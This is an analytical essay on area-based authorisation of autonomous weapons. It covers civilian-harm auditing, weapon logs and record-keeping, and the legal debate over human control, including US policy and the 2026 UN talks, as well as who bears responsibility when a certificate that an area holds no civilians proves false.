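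On the day of the Kabul drone strike, 29 August 2021, the American military said it had hit a vehicle carrying explosives and cited large secondary explosions as confirmation. Three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike".

Reporters from the New York Times went to the house and interviewed the driver's relatives and colleagues. They obtained security-camera footage of him filling containers with water at his workplace. Weapons experts who studied pictures of the courtyard found damage consistent with one missile but no sign of a second, larger explosion. The newspaper published its findings on 10 September. A week later the head of Central Command, General Kenneth McKenzie, admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

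The military had some of this information much earlier. Records the newspaper later obtained showed that analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, and within three hours assessed that at least three children were dead. Those reports were a strong reason to doubt the official account, though they didn't prove that the driver was innocent.

The office camera footage was the most valuable evidence because it was independent of the drone. It showed the same man on the same day from the ground, close enough to reveal what was in the containers. It also helped the reporters that the strike was in a capital city, the military had announced it, and the family could talk to them. Christoph Koettl of the newspaper's visual investigations team worked on the story, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. At a ruined farmhouse in cell 7, such a team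 would find no office cameras and perhaps no surviving neighbours, and the army would have no obvious reason to announce the attack.

Even when outsiders know where a strike hit, they may wait a long time for an official answer. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the Minab school. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, but another official told KEYT that the case needed more examination because the failures went back years. The Pentagon still had not published a result in October.

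### The American institutions and what remains of them

The United States built much of what such audits would need after reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The resulting plan of August 2022, according to Just Security, required teams at the military's commands to assess civilian harm and study who lived in the places they might attack. It had 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by September 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General. An instruction issued in December 2023 made the work standing policy. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires, was to provide the commands with training and analysis.

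The abandoned database would have been the most useful part for an auditor, because it would have stored reports from every command in one format and let people look for patterns across strikes. Developers had completed three of five test releases. The inspector general found that the Center needed the database for three of its nine legal purposes. None of the 11 objectives was complete when the deadline passed, and the steering committee had not met since December 2024. The deputy head of the Joint Staff objected that the department was still meeting its legal duties, but the inspector general replied that the deputy head had offered no new evidence.

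Hegseth cut the programme's staff by far more than commanders recommended. Early in 2025, he asked them whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the programme. Rose and Allam report that nine commands chose the 65 per cent cut and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. The programme still fell from nearly 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command's team to one. The Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and officials told The Intercept that those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

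In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, but in April 2026 the under secretary for policy proposed a smaller programme with 70 full-time staff. The proposal would restore teams at the regional commands and move the Center from the army to the Joint Staff. At the end of August, Bowman and Fadel (2026) reported in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that the department was considering a partial restoration.

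The U.S. military still publishes some counts. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians and wounding 243 in its air campaign in Yemen in 2025. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 deaths there. The gap between the two death counts is far smaller than in Iraq and Syria, perhaps because two widely reported strikes caused most of the deaths. The official figure leaves out everyone killed in American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

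The war with Iran shows that strikes go largely unexamined when auditing lacks staff. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). He knew of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. Nobody had examined a sample of the others, so these figures don't give a failure rate.

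The Center has developed an AI assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an army exercise. The assistant could help staff prepare certificates and help auditors sort through thousands of reports. But the 97 per cent figure measures only speed, and an army would need ground truth to check whether the assessments were accurate.

### Comparable bodies elsewhere

The NATO force in Afghanistan set up a small cell in 2008 to track civilian casualties, and its data helped commanders see which practices caused them. Since 2014, Israel's army has had a fact-finding body staffed by officers from outside the chain of command under investigation. It passes its findings to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal case. This process is suited to finding out whether somebody broke the law, but it is a poor way to measure how often an area believed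 to be free of civilians was not.

A Dutch air strike on an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed at least 70 civilians in June 2015. The Dutch government took more than four years to acknowledge its role publicly. It has paid millions in compensation to victims of its strikes in Iraq. For years the defence ministry said that footage of the Hawija attack no longer existed, but in 2025 it announced that it had found some at an air base. An archive outside the ministry might have prevented this mistake.

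Additional Protocol I also provides for a standing International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission of 15 independent experts. It can investigate serious violations between states that accept its authority, or in other cases if the parties consent. It led its first inquiry in 2017, into an explosion that killed a member of an international monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019, so the commission would need Russian consent to investigate most strikes on the current front in Ukraine.

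Some governments are still trying to share methods. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that a group the United States had helped to found met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 without an American delegation.

### What a weapon's log could add

An autonomous weapon could record more about an attack than a pilot remembers. A useful log would contain the certificate and software version loaded before launch, the weapon's estimated position, the image it used to select a target, the score it gave that target, and the time. An investigator could then distinguish a drone that strayed out of its cell from one that mistook a hoe for a rifle.

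The log should also cover people the weapon did not attack. A drone that hunts over a cell for ten minutes is in effect searching it again while the certificate is valid. If it films a woman hanging out washing and leaves her alone, the certificate was false, though nobody was harmed. Headquarters could learn from such cases without waiting for somebody to die. The drone's footage would still miss people its camera can't see, and if the software mistakes civilians for fighters, a person has to review the footage to find the error.

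The log is hard to recover because a drone that attacks by crashing into its target usually destroys its own memory. The drone could transmit the log before impact, but the 300-metre dive in the earlier example lasts only 15 seconds. Over a hypothetical weak link that carries 10 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds and a 200-byte text record takes under a fifth of a second. The headquarters might therefore receive the time, position and score but not the picture that an auditor needs to check them, and under heavy jamming it would receive nothing.

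A second drone could watch from a distance, store the video and fly home, but this requires an extra aircraft, which may still be too far away to distinguish a soldier from a farmer. Designers could also put the strike drone's memory in a tougher case, as they do for airliners' flight recorders, but on enemy ground the enemy is more likely than the auditor to recover it. Ukrainian investigators have learned a good deal from the computers in wrecked Russian drones. Encryption could protect the contents, but the auditor still couldn't use a recorder that the enemy had taken.

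The logs that do come back are a biased sample, because a drone that finds no target may return with its memory intact, while one that attacks does not. Suppose a unit launches 1,000 drones, 600 return and 400 attack. The 600 clean logs contain no information about the 400 attacks. Auditors should list every launch and mark missing logs as missing, so that nobody counts them as clean. All ten drones near Chasiv Yar would have their logs marked as missing, regardless of what the piloted drones filmed afterwards.

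The records made before launch have none of these problems. The certificate, the search video, the analysts' messages and the program loaded into the weapon are on the army's own computers, where jamming at the front can't erase them. If any are missing, somebody at headquarters has to explain why.

### Who could hold the records

The unit that signed the certificate is the worst choice to keep the files, since they may be evidence against it. A higher headquarters is better but wants the campaign to look successful. An inspector general is more independent and can handle secret material, as the blunt American report of May 2026 shows. But inspectors general also depend on political protection. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025.

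An outside body such as the UN or a court would be harder for one government to pressure. But during a war, few armies would hand over files that reveal their sensors and informants. They could instead give the outside body a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, and in practice changing even one word of the file produces a different hash. If headquarters deposits the hashes of each certificate and its evidence before the window opens, an inspector can later confirm that the files are the originals.

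Certificates also need consecutive numbers, or an officer could fail to deposit the embarrassing ones unnoticed. The outside body could then draw numbers at random and ask the inspector general to examine each matching file by a set deadline. A hash can't prove that the evidence was true or complete when somebody filed it, and an army can still block the audit by refusing to open the files. But the refusal would be visible, and the outside body could report how many of the drawn certificates were never examined.

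This arrangement would protect the evidence about how the commander decided. To learn who was in the cell, the auditor still needs people who were near it, and they may have little reason to trust the army that attacked. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, criticise the American retreat partly because it has left victims without access to amends. Access to amends also matters for audits, because a family that can report a death and expect an answer has a reason to come forward with names, photographs and the time of the explosion, which may be the only independent record of who was there.

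## Whether signing for an area counts as human control

Suppose the complete archive for cell 7 shows that the commander studied the evidence and signed at 13:59, and that at 14:07 a drone killed a man whom nobody at headquarters had seen. No treaty defines what a human must do to control an attack like this. Most governments accept that people must exercise some judgement or control over autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether approving an area for a set period can replace deciding on each target.

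### The argument for deciding by area

Carey argues that the choice of cell, time window and target class strongly affects who gets attacked, and that a commander has time to make that choice carefully, unlike an operator who approves a strike every few seconds. If that is right, the real human decision is made when the commander signs for the area, and the signature records who made it.

The choice of place matters a great deal for civilians. The example weapon described earlier encounters half of the people who walk into a cell and wrongly attacks one in five of those it encounters. The table shows roughly how many civilians it would attack in 100 one-hour windows.

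| Who approves each attack | 0.1 walkers per square kilometre | 0.01 walkers per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0.5 |
| A hurried operator who catches one mistake in ten | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| A careful operator who catches four mistakes in five | 1 | 0.1 |

Sending the weapon to emptier ground saves more civilians than adding a careful operator. But this is true only if the ground is in fact emptier, while an operator with a video link can spare someone the commander didn't expect. The two safeguards work best together, so a well-chosen area is a poor reason to remove the operator where the link still works.

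The more certificates a commander must sign, the less time she has for each. People keep walking into cells, so a certificate must cover a short window to be reliable. If a headquarters keeps 20 cells active for eight hours and uses ten-minute windows, it needs 960 certificates, or one every 30 seconds. Twenty officers sharing the work would have ten minutes per certificate. With one-hour windows, a single officer would have three minutes per certificate, but many more of the certificates would be false. Carey wants to free human judgement from the pace of the attacks, but the short windows needed for accurate certificates would bring back much of the time pressure.

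Supporters also cite weapons already in service, such as Aegis, which is Carey's example, and the Phalanx gun, which Deptula lists. The ICRC agrees that armed forces already use autonomous weapons, but adds that a human supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Most also operate only where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. The record of these weapons is therefore good evidence for choosing an area and then watching it, but much weaker evidence for sending a drone where, as with a landmine, nobody can watch or stop it.

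### What the signer doesn't know

Critics say the signer knows too little about the particular attack to judge it. The ICRC points out that users of an autonomous weapon cannot choose "or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

The signer for cell 7 knows less about a strike than artillery commanders do, though a supporter could reply that those commanders often can't see their targets either. Artillery commanders know where they are aiming, so they can find out what is there and estimate the harm. The signer knows only that an attack may happen anywhere inside the boundary.

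Not knowing which target the weapon will pick matters if that knowledge could have changed the officer's decision. If a cell in open desert holds ten enemy tanks and nothing else, she would approve an attack on any of them, so knowing which one adds little. In a ruined village, one truck may be carrying shells and the next may be carrying wounded soldiers. Suppose she would refuse one attack in 50 if she could see each target. In a window with 20 attacks, the chance that the weapon makes at least one attack she would have refused is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. An army could estimate the refusal rate for different kinds of terrain by showing officers recordings from piloted drones, stopped just before the attack, and asking whether they would go ahead.

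The duty to verify targets raises a similar difficulty. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides verification into four tasks:

- gathering information
- assessing how reliable it is
- deciding whether the target is legally open to attack
- establishing which particular person or object is the target

Sari, a professor of international law, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object attacked, so it continues until someone or something has identified it. A commander who leaves that step to the weapon therefore cannot complete the verification when she activates it. In cell 7, she can search the ground, question her sources and decide that enemy tanks are lawful targets, but only the drone can establish, eight minutes later, that the object in front of it is one of those tanks.

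The ICRC wants the commander to finish the legal assessment of every strike the weapon could make before activating it, and says she cannot delegate that assessment to a machine. She could do this only if tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings left few possible outcomes. According to Sari, part of the verification must still be done after activation, when a commander without a communications link to the weapon can no longer contribute. In a varied place such as a village, a signature alone would not be enough under either account.

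A true certificate would reduce both problems, because the cell would hold no civilians to mistake for soldiers or to weigh against the military gain. But the commander can rarely be sure the certificate is true, and Sari notes that a commander has to verify a target before judging whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. If there is a 4 per cent chance that civilians are present, as in the invented certificate for cell 7, the commander has to weigh possible civilian deaths against the value of a target that nobody has identified yet.

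### The limits the ICRC proposes

The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all those designed or used to target people. It would limit the rest in several ways:

- the types of target they may attack
- how long they operate, over what area and on what scale
- the situations in which forces may use them, which would exclude any place where civilians or civilian objects are present

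It would also require human supervision, with timely deactivation or, where necessary, self-destruction.

The ban on targeting people would rule out the drones reportedly tested near Chasiv Yar, and any version of Carey's scheme that targets soldiers on foot. It doesn't depend on anyone knowing who is in a cell, and it would also protect wounded and surrendering soldiers from being targeted. But it would protect healthy enemy soldiers too, whom an army may lawfully kill with artillery or piloted drones. An army facing infantry attacks under heavy jamming would give up a weapon that might help it hold its positions.

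A treaty that allowed autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present would require the kind of certificate examined here. Before launch, a commander would have to establish that a given area would be free of civilians for a given time. She would need a standard of certainty, a search and an expiry time, whether or not anyone called the result a certificate. If the treaty did not set the standard, one army might accept an 11-second scan as proof while another required an hour of video and calls to former residents.

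The ICRC's limit is also stricter than Carey's definition of a low-risk cell because it covers civilian objects as well as people. A deserted farmhouse is normally still a civilian object, so the limit, read literally, would exclude most evacuated villages even if the commander could prove everyone had left. The limit would be much easier to meet at sea or in open desert.

Limits on targets make a false certificate less dangerous. In the earlier example, restricting the weapon to tanks cut the expected number of civilians attacked by a factor of 200. Inspectors can also test a target profile before a war, using pictures of tractors, buses and tanks, but they can't test whether a particular cell will be empty of civilians. If governments could agree on only one of these rules, the limit on targets would probably protect more civilians than a rule that no civilians be present, which commanders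 often cannot verify. In August, the ICRC (2026) asked the UN's expert group to add the ban on targeting people to its draft text, along with a restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

### What American rules require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require approval of each target. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A jammed drone can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

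The directive therefore uses the basic elements of Carey's scheme, a place and a period. But it sets no maximum for either, and it doesn't require the area to be free of civilians. It does require the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Sari quotes the directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator who sees six trucks on a screen and sends a drone to attack them is using it semi-autonomously. If the operator instead tells the drone to attack any military truck in cell 7, the drone is an autonomous weapon, even though a human has approved the cell and the type of target.

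On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to produce an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The government had not published one by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report on a Washington Post article. The 2023 text was therefore still the published rule.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, has tried to write the existing policy into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the Senate Armed Services Committee adopted his amendment to the annual defence bill on 11 June. The committee voted 18 to nine to send the bill to the full Senate, but Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency. Congress had not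 completed the bill by early December, so the amendment was not yet law.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would effectively override Trump's order by preventing the Pentagon from removing humans from decisions to use force. It would do this by codifying the 2023 directive, but that directive leaves room for decisions by area. A commander who chose the cell, window and target class could argue that she had exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The amendment would make the policy harder to weaken, but it would probably not stop a scheme like Carey's.

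### The UN talks

The main international talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They set up a group of government experts to settle the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026.

The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained several measures that would affect kill boxes. States "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should confine it to "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects, to make harm to civilians less likely. They should also make sure someone can deactivate it in time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The draft didn't require the area to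 be free of civilians, so a state could follow the perimeter measure even if it drew the perimeter around an inhabited village, although the ordinary law of war would still apply there.

The draft also called for states to have a human assess the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. It didn't specify whether the human had to do this for each target or could do it once for a whole cell.

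The experts' chair later told a United Nations meeting preparing for the convention's Review Conference that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to Tan, American and Russian diplomats had pushed through deletions on the last day, in a closed meeting with about ten lawyers on each side, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The deletions removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that states take ethics into account, and that a human review AI-identified military targets before an attack. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the same Washington Post report. A requirement to review each target would have obstructed Carey's scheme most directly, because a drone without a communications link cannot show anyone the target it has found.

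In an automatic United Nations transcript from that day, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets and a class of targets. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group. If they choose only a class and the weapon selects which members to attack, the weapon is still autonomous. Carey's drones would count as autonomous weapons under this distinction.

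In the same session, Turkey said that references to human judgement and control should not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised beforehand. This reading is very close to the argument for permission by area. Turkey added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

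Many other governments wanted a binding agreement. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, 66 of them members of the convention. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

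The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, running over into the early hours of the 21st. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal grew weaker over the final two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the text in square brackets, which mark wording that is not agreed. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions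 and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by half past three.

The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view the outcome positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold thinks that states wanting a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention. They could do so without Russian or American consent, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

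No treaty written for autonomous weapons yet prohibits a commander from choosing a cell and leaving the choice of targets to a machine, or recognizes her signature as enough human control. The general law of war still applies to her, but when it requires her to complete her verification is unsettled.

### Who is responsible when a certificate is false

Critics also fear that the signer will take the blame for something she could not have known. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A junior officer who has to sign for a map drafted by software, with little time to check it and no authority to refuse, would fit this description.

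Criminal law protects the signer more than this criticism suggests. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court would have to prove intent and knowledge to convict her of intentionally attacking civilians. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means she lacked the required intent or knowledge. Some other courts have accepted a lower standard. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough but negligence could not. The table shows how these standards might apply to a civilian death in cell 7.

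| What the commander knew or did | Likely criminal liability |
|---|---|
| Searched carefully and reasonably believed no civilians were there | None |
| Signed without reading the evidence, but suspected nothing | Probably no war crime, but possibly a military offence such as dereliction of duty |
| Knew of a serious, unjustified risk to civilians and signed anyway | A possible war crime where recklessness is enough, but doubtful at the International Criminal Court |
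| Knew civilians were there and meant the weapon to attack them | A war crime |

Knowing that civilians are present is not always enough for a conviction, because the law permits some attacks that will also kill civilians. Prosecutors might then have to prove that the person who signed knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm.

Asking the commander for a probability gives her an incentive to understate the risk. If she writes that there is a 4 per cent chance of civilians, she creates evidence that she knew of a risk, which a less honest colleague would avoid by writing "none". But taking a known risk is reckless only if it was unjustified, and soldiers often have to accept some risk to civilians. Armies could reduce the incentive by making it an offence to falsify a probability and assuring officers that an honest figure will not by itself count against them.

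A commander can also be criminally responsible for crimes her subordinates commit if she knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This rule doesn't help much with a drone, because a machine cannot commit a crime. It could apply to her superior if officers knowingly signed false certificates in order to attack civilians and the superior ignored warnings about it.

In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people after its crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The military found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but concluded that they had not committed a war crime because they didn't know they were attacking a hospital. It disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. A signer whose certificate proved false might likewise lose her career without facing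 a criminal trial.

State responsibility covers more cases than criminal responsibility because it doesn't require a guilty individual. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. If an analyst, a software engineer and a commander each made a small mistake, and together they failed to take a feasible precaution, the state may be responsible even if none of them committed a crime. The state can't avoid this by blaming the drone, and the GGE on LAWS draft likewise stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

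But a state is normally responsible only if it has broken a rule. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the certificate was still false, there may be no violation, and the elderly couple's relatives may have no right to compensation. Governments sometimes pay anyway. After the hospital attack, the United States offered about $6,000 for each person killed. Even when a state has broken the law, relatives often depend on their own government to make a claim for them.

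The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for harm to civilians in war even when nobody acted unlawfully. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must already pay for damage the object causes on the ground, however careful the state was. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars.

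A similar rule would suit certificates, because the army has chosen the area and certified that no civilians will be in it. If a civilian dies there in an attack, the state would pay the family without requiring proof that anyone was careless. The family would still have to show that the dead person was a civilian. Because the army would save money by recording dead civilians as enemy fighters, someone outside the army would have to decide which of the dead were civilians.
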